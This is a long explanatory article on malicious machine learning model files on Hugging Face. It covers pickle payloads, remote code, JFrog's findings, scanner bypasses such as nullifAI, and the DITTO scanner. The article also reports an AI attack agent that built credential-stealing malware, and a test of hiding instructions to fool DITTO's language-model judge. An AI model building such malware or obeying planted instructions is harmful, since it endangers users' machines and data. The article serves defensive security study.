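# JFrog's findings on malicious machine learning models and the industry's response

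## How a model file can run code, and what JFrog found on Hugging Face

A trained machine learning model consists mostly of numbers, called its weights, and a description of the calculations that use them, called its architecture. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from one they download from a model hub, a website where people publish trained models. Some file formats used on these hubs can hold instructions as well as numbers, and a computer that loads such a file carries out the instructions. Anyone who can upload a model can therefore try to run a program on other people's machines. Security researchers call the harmful part of a malicious file its payload.

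Hugging Face is by far the largest hub. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counted 752,269 models there in July 2024, compared with 41,346 on the next largest hub. By September 2026, Hugging Face had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The same article announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. The sale should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

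JFrog sells software that companies use to store and check the components of their own programs. One product, Artifactory, can serve as a company's private store for models and as a proxy for Hugging Face, so that employees' downloads pass through it. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes this setup. JFrog also employs security researchers who look for malicious uploads in public repositories and add their findings to a database that its products use to block downloads. JFrog therefore has a commercial interest in malicious models being a serious problem, so what it counted deserves a close look.

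### What happens when a program loads a pickle file

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. An object in a running program can be of almost any type, including types that the programmer invented, and pickle copes with this variety by storing a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the object. Programmers call the rebuilding deserialization. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe how it works. Python contains a small interpreter for pickle instructions, which reads them one at a time and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the most recent item first. The steps that matter for security are these:

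1. An import instruction gives the name of a module and of a function or class inside it. The interpreter fetches that function and puts it on the stack.
2. Further instructions put values on the stack and gather them into a set of arguments.
3. An instruction named "reduce" takes the function and the arguments off the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result back.
4. A stop instruction ends the process, and the program receives whatever lies on top of the stack as the loaded object.

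In a harmless file, the function might build an array of numbers, but the format does not restrict which function a file can name. If the file names the function that passes commands to the operating system, and the arguments contain a command, the third step runs that command. This happens during loading, before the program has an object that anyone could inspect or reject.

The attack uses a normal feature of Python, not a bug. A Python class can define a special method, `__reduce__`, to specify which function should rebuild its objects, and legitimate software depends on it. An attacker writes a class whose `__reduce__` method specifies a dangerous function instead. Pickle can also alter existing objects in the running program, outside the model, which Qin and colleagues class as a separate danger from calling functions.

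PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building models, has this problem because it saves models with pickle. A PyTorch model file is often an archive containing a pickle stream. PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, extracts the stream and runs it through the pickle interpreter. The person loading the model may never have heard of pickle, and the file name need not mention it.

Pickle is still used, although safer formats exist, such as Hugging Face's safetensors. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 model files that depend on pickle, in 929 of the repositories (9.3%). The publishers of these files included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million monthly downloads. A user who refused every pickle file would have to do without some well-known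 models.

### Keras Lambda layers and remote code

Models built with Keras, a framework in the TensorFlow family, can carry code in a different way. They can contain a Lambda layer, a step in the model's calculation for which the author supplies an arbitrary Python function. HDF5, one common Keras file format, saves this layer using Python's `marshal` module, which Zhao and colleagues group with pickle as insecure. They rate HDF5 as less exposed than pickle overall because the danger lies in one kind of layer. Whether the code runs also depends on how the user loads the model. Hugging Face's `transformers` library, a standard tool for loading models, takes only the weights from TensorFlow files and so leaves out the Lambda layer, but loading the same file with the framework's own functions can still run the code.

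Remote code consists of Python files in a model's repository that run on the user's machine if the user permits it. It doesn't require a special model file. Some newer models need this feature. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) points out that configuration files could fully describe older neural networks because these used standard layers. A research group that invents a new attention mechanism has to supply the code for it along with the weights, or every user would have to write that code again. When a user loads such a model with `trust_remote_code=True`, the `transformers` library downloads the Python files and runs them with the same privileges as any other program the user starts.

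Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of the 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. A few dozen new repositories with such code appeared each month in late 2022, and 4,898 appeared in April 2025. The great majority are presumably harmless. The researchers use DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese reasoning model, to show how the setting that allows custom code to run works. This permission is a weak safeguard because users have to grant it for respectable models too, and Siddiq and colleagues caution that a good reputation or a high download count may lead people to ignore the warnings.

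The researchers also ran several model scanners, programs that check model files for dangerous content before anyone loads them, on the repositories they had collected. The scanners flagged none of the code that would run when a model was loaded. These tools mainly examine saved model files and mostly don't check the Python files stored alongside them.

All three routes work only if somebody loads the model, so an attacker also has to win some trust. Siddiq and colleagues describe the simplest method, in which the attacker copies a legitimate model, adds harmful code, and uploads the result as an improved version. Hijacking a trusted account would work better, because existing users would receive the change from a source they already rely on. Zhao and colleagues add a variant in which the attacker registers an abandoned name that once belonged to a respected organisation.

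### JFrog's study of February 2024

In February 2024, JFrog published the results of its monitoring in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. Its researchers had built a system that examined every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. They focused on PyTorch and Keras files because both formats are popular and methods for hiding code in them were already public. They reported about 100 models with "real, harmful payloads" and said the count excluded false positives.

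JFrog published the breakdown as charts. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that summarizes the figures, about 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch and the rest used Keras. Around 20% opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands. Around 50% could hijack objects on the user's device. JFrog's text does not explain what this largest category covers or how much harm such a payload could do.

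JFrog described in detail a PyTorch model that a new user, baller423, had uploaded in a repository named goober2. The researchers analyzed the file with Fickling, a tool for pickle files, and found that its author had used the `__reduce__` method to insert a reverse shell. The payload had one version for Windows and another for other systems, and it connected to a real address on the internet. JFrog saw this as the decisive difference from the usual demonstration, in which a researcher shows that code can run by opening the calculator or sending a signal to a server.

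The repository disappeared, but copies of the payload with other addresses soon turned up. One was in baller13, a model uploaded by the user star23, whose page told people not to download it. Hugging Face blocked another star23 model after several reports from users. JFrog inferred from the reports that these users had been victims of the model.

The researchers set up a decoy machine, isolated from any sensitive network, to find out what the attacker wanted. They stocked it with false credentials and software a data scientist would use, then connected it to the attacker's server. The server accepted the connection, but nobody sent a command, and the connection closed after a day.

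### How many of the hundred were attacks

JFrog says in its post that the hundred or so models it counted carry real, harmful payloads, but later says that most "malicious" payloads are attempts by researchers and bug hunters (people who look for security flaws in return for rewards) to get code to run "for seemingly legitimate purposes". These statements seem to conflict, unless the later one refers to a wider set of models from which JFrog removed the harmless demonstrations before counting. JFrog does not say whether it did this, and it gives no list of the hundred or so models that outsiders could use to check its classification.

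It is unclear whether goober2, JFrog's main example, came from an attacker or a researcher. The address in its payload belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research and education network, which JFrog thought might point to researchers. The notice on the baller13 page also suggests a researcher, since a criminal has little reason to warn people off. DeepLearning.AI's summary gives KREONET as the apparent origin of "many other flagged models" too, but JFrog's text links only goober2 to the network. The baller13 payload pointed to a host that appeared to be in a commercial data centre.

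The decoy machine showed that a server was listening, but it received no commands. That is weak evidence of whether a researcher or a criminal was responsible. A researcher who only wanted to prove a point would not have sent any, but neither would a criminal who had lost interest or recognised the trap. The complaints from users are better evidence of harm, though the post reports no resulting theft or damage.

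JFrog argues that it hardly matters whether the uploaders were researchers. Researchers are not supposed to publish working attacks, and in its view publishing goober2 broke that rule because the payload connected to a real address. This is a fair point about risk, since a reverse shell gives somebody control of the victim's computer whatever its author intended, and a stranger who loads the file cannot know that intention. Intent does matter, however, when interpreting JFrog's count. Its evidence supports the claim that about 100 models on the hub could have harmed a user, but falls well short of showing 100 criminal attacks.

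An independent count from the same year was close to JFrog's. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, built a detection system and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The system monitored over 705,000 models and identified 91 as malicious, about one in 7,700. It also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. The payloads included reverse shells, theft of credentials from web browsers, and programs that collected information about the victim's system. The researchers published the files they found, which JFrog had not done in its post.

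This makes it unlikely that JFrog inflated the total by much. It does not show whether the models were uploaded with malicious intent, since the system classified them by what their code does, and a researcher's reverse shell behaves like a criminal's. Adding the two counts together may count many models twice, because both cover the same hub at nearly the same time.

### What changed by 2026

JFrog's more recent cases leave less doubt about motive. In April 2026, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) described a malicious package on npm, the main public repository for JavaScript software. Installing the package downloaded a program from a public Hugging Face repository. The program recorded keystrokes and monitored the clipboard. On command, it could also search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, pack up files, and upload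 them to the attacker's private Hugging Face datasets. This was plainly theft, and the attacker used Hugging Face as free storage for the malware and the stolen data, without relying on anyone loading a model.

The next case combined that use of the hub with a malicious model. JFrog published it on 24 November 2026 under the title "The Agent That Robbed Itself", and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes it in detail. A new account had uploaded a model that posed as a version of Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. Its configuration file directed the loading software to the attacker's Python files, so anyone who permitted remote code would run the payload before the software read any weights. The attacker also put the same payload in two pickle files and tried to run code through the chat template, a short piece of text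 with embedded instructions that arranges a user's messages in the form a model expects.

The payload collected the settings and access keys that servers commonly keep in memory, and saved them as a new file in the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. It first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the machine that had produced it, and so published the attacker's own secrets, including a key for OpenAI's service, a database password and a list of tasks. JFrog concluded from these with high confidence that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent for carrying out attacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

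Five hours after the first model, the same account published another under a new name. This one contained only code, with no weights, and appeared to target one kind of server for running models. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. A scanner that looks for dangerous pickle instructions had no pickle file to examine, a gap that Siddiq and colleagues had found in their tests earlier in the year. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog's researchers found no sign that the payload had reached an outside victim.

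The pickle files were probably the least useful part of this campaign. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has refused to load such files by default, and the `transformers` library renders chat templates in a restricted environment that blocks attacks through them. Servers that render templates without that restriction remain vulnerable. To attack a user with current software and default settings, the attacker therefore needed permission to run remote code. In 2024 JFrog could treat pickle as the main danger, with Keras a distant second. By late 2026 a file that relied only on pickle would fail on many machines, and attackers had better prospects with the parts of a repository that users run deliberately.

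Hugging Face responded faster this time, at least in this instance. The 2024 study criticized the site for marking suspicious pickle models as unsafe but leaving them available for download, and one star23 model was removed only after several users had complained. The same-day removal in November 2026 was an improvement, but the attacker in that campaign had published its own keys, and a more careful attacker's models might not be removed as quickly.

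Three days after JFrog's report, Düzgün (2026) published evidence that other formats need watching too. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, he reported five malicious models from a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub. They involved GGUF, a format widely used to run language models locally, which Zhao and colleagues had listed in 2024 as having no known way to run injected code. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of the file, after the model's numbers, and later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command to unpack it. Loading the file does not start the program, so a person, or an AI agent acting for one, must still run what the model prints.

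The "victims" in Düzgün's title are therefore 2,428 downloads, and how many led to an infection is unknown. The article also promotes a detection tool from the same website, Malspark. Because the article concerns GGUF files, its five models don't indicate a drop from the hundred that JFrog found. A new count of malicious pickle files would have to look for different things.

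## How scanners check model files, and how often they are wrong

Hugging Face considered banning pickle files, which would remove most of the danger from pickle on its site, and also considered doing nothing. It chose what it calls a middle ground "for now". People may upload pickle files, and the site scans them and attaches warnings to those that look dangerous, so much of users' safety depends on how well the scanners work. The company has not ruled out ending support for pickle later.

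### How Picklescan works

Hugging Face checks model files mainly with Picklescan, a free scanner started by Matthieu Maitre. Hugging Face had written a similar tool for its own use before it joined him on the project, in partnership with Microsoft.

Picklescan checks a model file without loading the model. It finds the pickle data, opening an archive if necessary, then reads the pickle instructions without carrying them out and lists every function and class that the file would import. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that Python includes a module for reading pickle files in this way.

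Next, Picklescan compares the imports with a denylist of functions known to be dangerous and an allowlist of functions known to be safe. It labels a file "dangerous" if an import is on the denylist and "suspicious" if an import is on neither list. Finally, it produces a report. In the example on PyPI, the site from which Python users install the tool, the scanned model calls `eval`, a function that runs text as code. The report lists `eval` and counts one infected file and one dangerous import.

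Visitors to Hugging Face can see the list of imports beside each file, with suspicious ones highlighted. Hugging Face warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof". The company does not actively audit Python packages for safety, and it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis. The site also runs ClamAV, an antivirus program that does not cover pickle attacks.

### Guardian and JFrog's scanner

Two commercial scanners check the same files and show their results on the same pages. One of them, Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, has been in use since October 2024. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, by 1 April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models.

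That is about 500 times as many models as JFrog had counted a year earlier, but the two companies counted different things. Guardian treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because an attacker can disguise harmful code as something ordinary. The 51,700 models therefore include an unknown and probably very large number of harmless ones.

Guardian gets some of its detection methods from huntr, a bug bounty programme that pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Huntr began accepting flaws in model file formats in October 2024, and Protect AI had incorporated more than 200 reports into Guardian by April 2025. Huntr's *New top bounty* offered up to $1,500 for a flaw involving pickle and up to $3,000 for one in any other format. Palo Alto Networks (2025), a large cybersecurity company, completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025 and added the technology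 to its Prisma AIRS security product. Huntr, which Palo Alto Networks also acquired, stopped taking reports about general open-source software on 30 June 2026, but it kept the programme for model files open and plans to turn it into a competition eventually.

JFrog added its own scanner to Hugging Face in March 2025. Like the others, the scanner looks for code embedded in a model. It then extracts the code and decompiles it into something close to readable Python. It converts the result to a standard form and examines how the code uses each function, so it can dismiss alerts about harmless uses. It also checks configuration files.

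JFrog (2025) argued that this was especially necessary for Keras models. Existing tools labelled a model "suspicious" if it had a Lambda layer, without examining the code inside. More than 28,000 models on Hugging Face had this label, including one with three million monthly downloads, and JFrog thought users had learned to ignore the label. One of these models ran a command that opened the Windows calculator. JFrog counted it as a malicious model that the other scanners had failed to identify properly, although in 2024 JFrog had treated opening the calculator as a sign of a harmless demonstration.

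### How malicious files got past Picklescan

In February 2025 ReversingLabs, a security company that sells a competing scanner, described two models on Hugging Face that contained reverse shells but had no "unsafe" warning. The models used a technique ReversingLabs called nullifAI, in which the pickle data began with the payload and became invalid shortly after it. Picklescan checked that the data was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error and did not report the payload. Python's pickle interpreter doesn't check this first, so the payload had already run by the time the interpreter reached the damaged part.

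ReversingLabs confirmed this with test files that only wrote text to disk. Picklescan flagged the intact file but not the damaged one, and both files wrote the text when the researchers loaded them.

These two models were probably less dangerous than the technique. Their author had compressed them in an unusual way that PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open, so a user who tried to load one normally would have got an error before the payload ran. ReversingLabs thought the compression was also the likely reason Picklescan had not flagged them. It thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than an attack on a particular group. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* pointed out that the name of one, ballr7, resembled those of models JFrog had found earlier. Judging by screenshots, the models had been on the site for more than eight months.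 Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of receiving ReversingLabs' report on 20 January, and changed Picklescan to identify threats in damaged files.

JFrog reported three more flaws to Picklescan's maintainers on 29 June 2025. They fixed all three in version 0.0.31 on 2 September, and JFrog described them publicly on 2 December in JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025):

- Picklescan relied on a file's name to decide how to read it. If the name did not match the contents, the scan could fail, while PyTorch looked at the contents and loaded the file.
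- Picklescan stopped when an archive failed a built-in check for data corruption. PyTorch ignores that check and loads the archive anyway.
- Picklescan compared imports with the exact module names on its denylist. It rated a dangerous function from a submodule (a smaller part of a listed module) as only "suspicious".

The third flaw concerned the denylist. The first two, and the damaged files in nullifAI, arose because the scanner and the loading software read the same file differently. Even with a perfect list of dangerous functions, a scanner can miss an attack if it never finds the instructions that the loader will carry out. Sonatype, another company that sells security software, had already found four flaws in Picklescan, which the maintainers fixed by version 0.0.23. At least three of those four also concerned file names or the structure of archives.

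Fixing these differences one at a time is slow, because model-loading software accepts many kinds of packaging and a separate scanner has to handle each one the same way. Qin and colleagues made seven malicious test files that used packaging methods from earlier research. Picklescan and two other open-source scanners, ModelScan and Fickling, failed to read any of them.

A failed scan doesn't show that a model is safe, and JFrog recommends that organisations remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. This rule would have stopped a damaged file of the nullifAI type, but it could also block many harmless models. Qin and colleagues surveyed popular repositories and found that Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 pickle files, about 7% of the pickle files in the survey. They inspected all 685 by hand and found nothing malicious.

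Despite these repairs, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) showed in July that malicious test files could still get past leading scanners, including those that JFrog and Protect AI run on Hugging Face.

### How many alerts are false

When JFrog introduced its scanner, it said it had analyzed all the models Hugging Face marked "unsafe" because of a pickle scan, and that more than 96% of them were harmless. Many of the false alerts came from `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to fetch a dangerous function, but YOLO, a popular family of models that find objects in images, uses it to fetch an ordinary part of the model. Picklescan detects the same import in both cases.

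JFrog's figure is the share of alerts that concern harmless files. The company published it to promote a scanner designed to reduce such alerts, so independent evidence is useful. Qin and colleagues, who work at universities in Canada and Britain, examined the 21 files marked "unsafe" in their survey of popular repositories. All 21 were harmless, and most were versions of YOLO that use `getattr`. The sample is small, and popular repositories are an unlikely place to find malware, but the result supports JFrog's claim that scanners often flag harmless files.

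The best-known number from Qin and colleagues is a false-positive rate, the proportion of harmless files that a scanner flags. They ran Picklescan on 706 harmless models, and it flagged 177 of them, or 25.1%. The 706 consisted of the 685 files without a valid scan result and the 21 that Hugging Face had already flagged as "unsafe". Including those 21 raised the rate only slightly, since Picklescan flagged 22.8% of the other 685.

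A false-positive rate of 25.1% and a false-alert share above 96% can both be true of the same scanner, because malicious files are rare. Suppose that a hub has 10,000 files, of which 10 are malicious, and that the scanner catches all 10. It also flags 25.1% of the 9,990 harmless files:

0.251 × 9,990 ≈ 2,507 false alerts

2,507 ÷ (2,507 + 10) ≈ 99.6% of alerts false

Someone who checked every alert would examine about 250 harmless files for each malicious one. Real malware is probably even rarer, since Zhao and colleagues found about one malicious model in 7,700.

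The result also depends on what counts as an alert. Pradhan and colleagues tested Picklescan on 3,000 harmless models from Hugging Face and recorded no false positives, most likely because they counted only "dangerous" results, while Qin and colleagues also counted "suspicious" ones. Qin and colleagues did credit Picklescan with detecting two attacks because it had flagged an unrecognised import.

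Even a scanner that rarely flags harmless files will produce mostly false alerts if malicious files are rarer still. Of the 8,859 files in the survey with valid results, Hugging Face labeled 2,998 "caution" (about a third) and only 21 "unsafe" (about 0.24%). JFrog's figure of 96% false alerts covers only the "unsafe" label. If 0.24% of harmless files get that label, and one model in 7,700 is malicious and also gets it, about 95% of "unsafe" labels would be false. This is a rough calculation with figures from different samples, but it suggests that JFrog's percentage is plausible.

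### The dispute over lists

JFrog accepts that a denylist cannot detect new kinds of attack, but still prefers one if a dedicated research team, such as its own, keeps it up to date. It argues that strict allowlists slow developers down, make them miss release dates, and encourage them to switch off security checks.

The main case for allowlists comes from *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) by Trail of Bits, which develops Fickling, the tool JFrog used to analyze the goober2 model. Trail of Bits argues that a complete denylist would have to cover the dangerous functions in virtually every Python library, which is "impossible in practice". ReversingLabs also thinks denylists adapt too slowly as threats change. Picklescan's history supports this criticism. After its maintainers fixed the flaws JFrog reported, its denylist still had another gap until version 0.0.33, according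 to stack.watch, a site that tracks software flaws.

An allowlist avoids this problem because it blocks any function that nobody has approved. Trail of Bits built one for Fickling by collecting the harmless imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories. In its own test, Fickling caught 100% of malicious files and correctly passed 99% of safe ones. Trail of Bits had made the malicious files by inserting payloads into the safe ones.

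Qin and colleagues got a very different result when they tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 1,051 pickle models (959 harmless and 92 malicious). The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could read.

| Scanner | How it decides | Files read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Picklescan | Denylist and allowlist | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
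| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Analysis of how the file uses each function | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Fickling flagged nearly every harmless model in one test, although Trail of Bits had reported that it passed 99%. The two tests probably used different allowlists. Qin and colleagues explain that Fickling's default list permits only a few basic Python types, so it rejects the library functions that most models need. Trail of Bits tested a longer list designed for machine learning, which users must turn on and which checks imports as the file loads. The poor result is a good reason not to rely on Fickling's default settings, but it does not refute the 99%. However, Trail of Bits measured that figure on public models much like those it had used to build the list, so Fickling would probably flag harmless models more often if they used less common libraries.

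ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, looks much better on false positives, but it could not read 218 of the 1,051 files. It also passed seven malicious files as safe and, judging by the published rates, failed to read nine other malicious files. Picklescan's 0% similarly leaves out malicious files that the scanner could not read, including the seven with unusual packaging.

These results show that a short denylist misses attacks and a short allowlist rejects almost everything. Longer lists would help with both problems, but no list can classify `getattr` correctly in every file, because the function is harmless in some and dangerous in others. A scanner has to examine what `getattr` does in each file.

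### Examining how a file uses its functions

DITTO tries to do this, and it also deals with the differences between scanners and loaders. It lets the normal loading software, such as PyTorch, find the pickle data in a file, then intercepts the data before the pickle interpreter can run it. DITTO then simulates the instructions. When it reaches an import or function call that could be dangerous, it records it without running it and tracks which later steps use the result.

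A full record can contain thousands of steps, most of them routine. DITTO discards the steps unconnected to a possible danger, which shortens the record by about 86% on average. It then gives the rest to a large language model, which judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model or doing something else. Removing the routine steps made the judgments cheaper and more accurate. When the researchers left them in, false positives rose from 7 to 50.

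With its default language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DITTO read all 1,051 files and caught all 92 malicious ones, but wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless files per run. In the earlier example of 10,000 files, this would mean about 70 false alerts instead of 2,507. Seven out of eight alerts would still be false, but a small team could check them all. DITTO also gives reviewers the relevant steps and its reasoning, while Picklescan gives them little more than the name of an import. DITTO takes about 4.2 seconds per file, compared with 0.2 seconds for Picklescan.

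Qin and colleagues designed both the scanner and the benchmark, whose malicious files came mostly from known attacks. Nobody has yet shown that DITTO works as well against attackers who know how it operates. Its accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, but made no mistakes on the benchmark with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most of the files it missed were simple demonstrations that did no real harm.

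Using a language model also creates a new weakness, because an attacker can add an instruction to the file telling the model to treat the code as safe. The researchers tested this by hiding a payload and a misleading instruction among more than 800 harmless steps, and DITTO still identified the payload. They describe the test as preliminary. DITTO's code is public, so an attacker could try many different instructions on their own copy before uploading anything.

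## Safetensors and restricted loaders

Developers can avoid much of the need for scanning by saving weights in a format that cannot hold executable code. Hugging Face released such a format, safetensors, in September 2022. People who still need pickle files can open them with a restricted loader, which permits only the functions on an allowlist.

### What a safetensors file contains

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the library that reads and writes the format, describes a file with three parts:

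1. The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, which is the length of the header.
2. The header is text in JSON, a common notation for structured data. For each array of numbers in the model, it lists a name, the type of number, the shape of the array, and the positions where its data begins and ends.
3. The rest of the file holds the numbers, as raw bytes.

Suppose a model has a single array, "w", with the numbers 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. A 32-bit number takes up 4 bytes, so the array needs 4 × 4 = 16 bytes. The header would be:

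`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

This text is 57 bytes long, so the file starts with the number 57 and its total size is 8 + 57 + 16 = 81 bytes. To load it, a program reads the 57, then reads the next 57 bytes as the header. It calculates that a 2×2 array of 4-byte numbers needs 16 bytes, then checks that this matches the positions 0 and 16 and that the data ends where the file ends. Then it copies the 16 bytes into memory.

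The program never calls a function that the file's author chose, because the header has no field for one. An author may add notes in a metadata entry, but the library accepts only text there and doesn't run it. If an attacker typed the name of a dangerous function into the header, it would only label an array, whereas in a pickle file the interpreter would fetch the function and could call it.

A safetensors file cannot store the model's architecture, so the code for the calculations has to come from elsewhere. Usually a library such as `transformers` already has it. Otherwise the user has to allow remote code to run.

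Safetensors files also load quickly, which has attracted developers who care little about security. According to the documentation, the format cut the time to load the large language model BLOOM onto eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

### The audit of March 2023

Even a format without instructions could be dangerous if the program reading it had a serious bug. Trail of Bits, which sells security reviews and develops Fickling, examined Hugging Face's safetensors library from 20 to 24 March 2023. It listed its client as EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face ordered the audit in collaboration with EleutherAI and Stability AI, known for its image generators.

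Two consultants each spent a week assessing the security of the safetensors library (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*). They ran automated tools on the code, looked at what the existing tests covered, and read through the library for mistakes in handling data and memory. They also wrote tests to check that arrays came back unchanged after saving and loading.

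They reported ten problems. None was of high severity, three were medium, three were low, and three were informational. They could not determine the severity of the tenth. The medium problems were:

- The library accepted extra data after the last array. An attacker could attach a second model in another format, so that two programs would load different models from the same file. The consultants demonstrated the trick by making the PDF of their own report double as a ZIP archive.
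- A calculation of an array's size could overflow and give the wrong answer, which could crash the program.
- The library had too few tests with deliberately malformed files.

Trail of Bits checked the fixes on 26 April and counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. The library now rejects files with extra data at the end. The unresolved problem was an informational finding about arrays that contain no numbers. Hugging Face had banned these arrays but reversed the change because PyTorch sometimes produces them.

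Some of the nine repairs only improved the documentation. One of these dealt with headers that list the same name twice. Hugging Face's library rejects such a file, but other programs may silently keep one of the entries, and different programs might keep different ones. Trail of Bits recommended replacing JSON in a later version of the format. Hugging Face kept JSON and documented a ban on duplicates, warning that "Not all parsers may respect this."

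EleutherAI announced that the audit had found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. This is good evidence that Hugging Face's library has no such flaw, but a week's review of one version cannot rule out every bug, and Trail of Bits warned against treating its list of findings as complete. The audit also did not test other programs that read safetensors files.

The announcement's list of important findings omitted the problem of undetermined severity, which did involve running code. The problem was in a script that converts old PyTorch files to safetensors. The script had to load the old file first with PyTorch's unrestricted loading function, so a malicious file could take over the computer doing the conversion. Trail of Bits did not know whether Hugging Face ran this script on its own site. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step, and Trail of Bits marked the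 problem as resolved.

### How an attacker could hijack the conversion service

Hugging Face ran the script on its site as a free service for converting models. Anyone could enter the name of any public repository, and the service would load its PyTorch file and save the weights as safetensors. An official account, SFconvertbot, then sent the new file to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore.

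In February 2024 HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, showed that a malicious PyTorch model could run code inside Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024) explains that the service loaded files in the same unsafe way as the conversion script. The warning added after the audit appeared only to people who ran the script from the command line.

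HiddenLayer's researchers first tried the attack on their own copy of the service. They then submitted a malicious model to the real one and confirmed that its code could contact a server outside Hugging Face. That code could also have accessed the bot's token, which would have let an attacker send pull requests to any repository on the site in the bot's name. The researchers say they did not take the token.

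They also built an imitation of the service and found that their changes to the running program persisted after they refreshed the page. An attacker might therefore have been able to tamper with every model that other people later converted on the real service. The resulting safetensors files still could not have run code, but their weights could have come from a different model, or from one trained to misbehave in response to a particular input. An owner would have had trouble noticing this, because nobody can judge a model by looking at its weights.

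The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft were among the organisations that had accepted them. One of the Google models had 3.8 million downloads in a month. An attack could therefore have spread widely. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had compromised that model, and it reported no real attack on the service.

HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing, to give it time to close the service or add protection. Hugging Face's response is less clear. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) reports a spike of 131 conversions on 27 March 2024 and suggests, without firm evidence, that Hugging Face had just released a repaired version.

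Converting old files can still be risky. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in the `transformers` library's code for converting one family of speech models. The code treated text from the old model as Python without checking it properly, so a malicious model could run commands on the computer of anyone who converted it.

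### How much pickle remains in use

Casey and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame published their study of developers in January 2025. They followed 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were created before safetensors and were still active in 2024. By August 2024, developers had made 418 changes that added safetensors files to these repositories. They made 95.7% of these changes by accepting pull requests from the conversion service, so few of them seem to have switched formats on their own initiative.

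Across the whole site, owners had accepted 13.9% of the service's pull requests and left 83.5% open. Some complained that converted models failed to load or gave worse results. Many others may not have noticed a request that a stranger had started. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

Repositories that accepted a safetensors file rarely deleted their pickle files. Among the 1,032 repositories, 98.7% of those that had used the service kept their old PyTorch files. This matters less to people who use `transformers`, which loads the safetensors file if it can, but other software may still load the old one.

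*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that, in March 2025, about 44.9% of the 16,661 model repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files. Many of these also offered safetensors, but those that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

Qin and colleagues found a much lower figure, 9.3%, for the year to June 2026. They looked only at newly created repositories, while Kellas and colleagues included popular repositories of any age, so the two numbers do not show a fall from 45% to 9%. More likely, most publishers of new models now avoid pickle, while older pickle models stay popular.

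In April 2026 safetensors moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Mitchell (2026), in *PyTorch Foundation adds Safetensors for safer AI models*, quotes two Hugging Face employees who called this a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default". The announcement included no change to how PyTorch saves models.

### Restricted loaders and the models they refuse

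A restricted loader stops with an error when a pickle file tries to import a function that is not on the allowlist. Unlike a scanner, it both checks and loads the file, so an attacker cannot exploit differences in how two programs read it.

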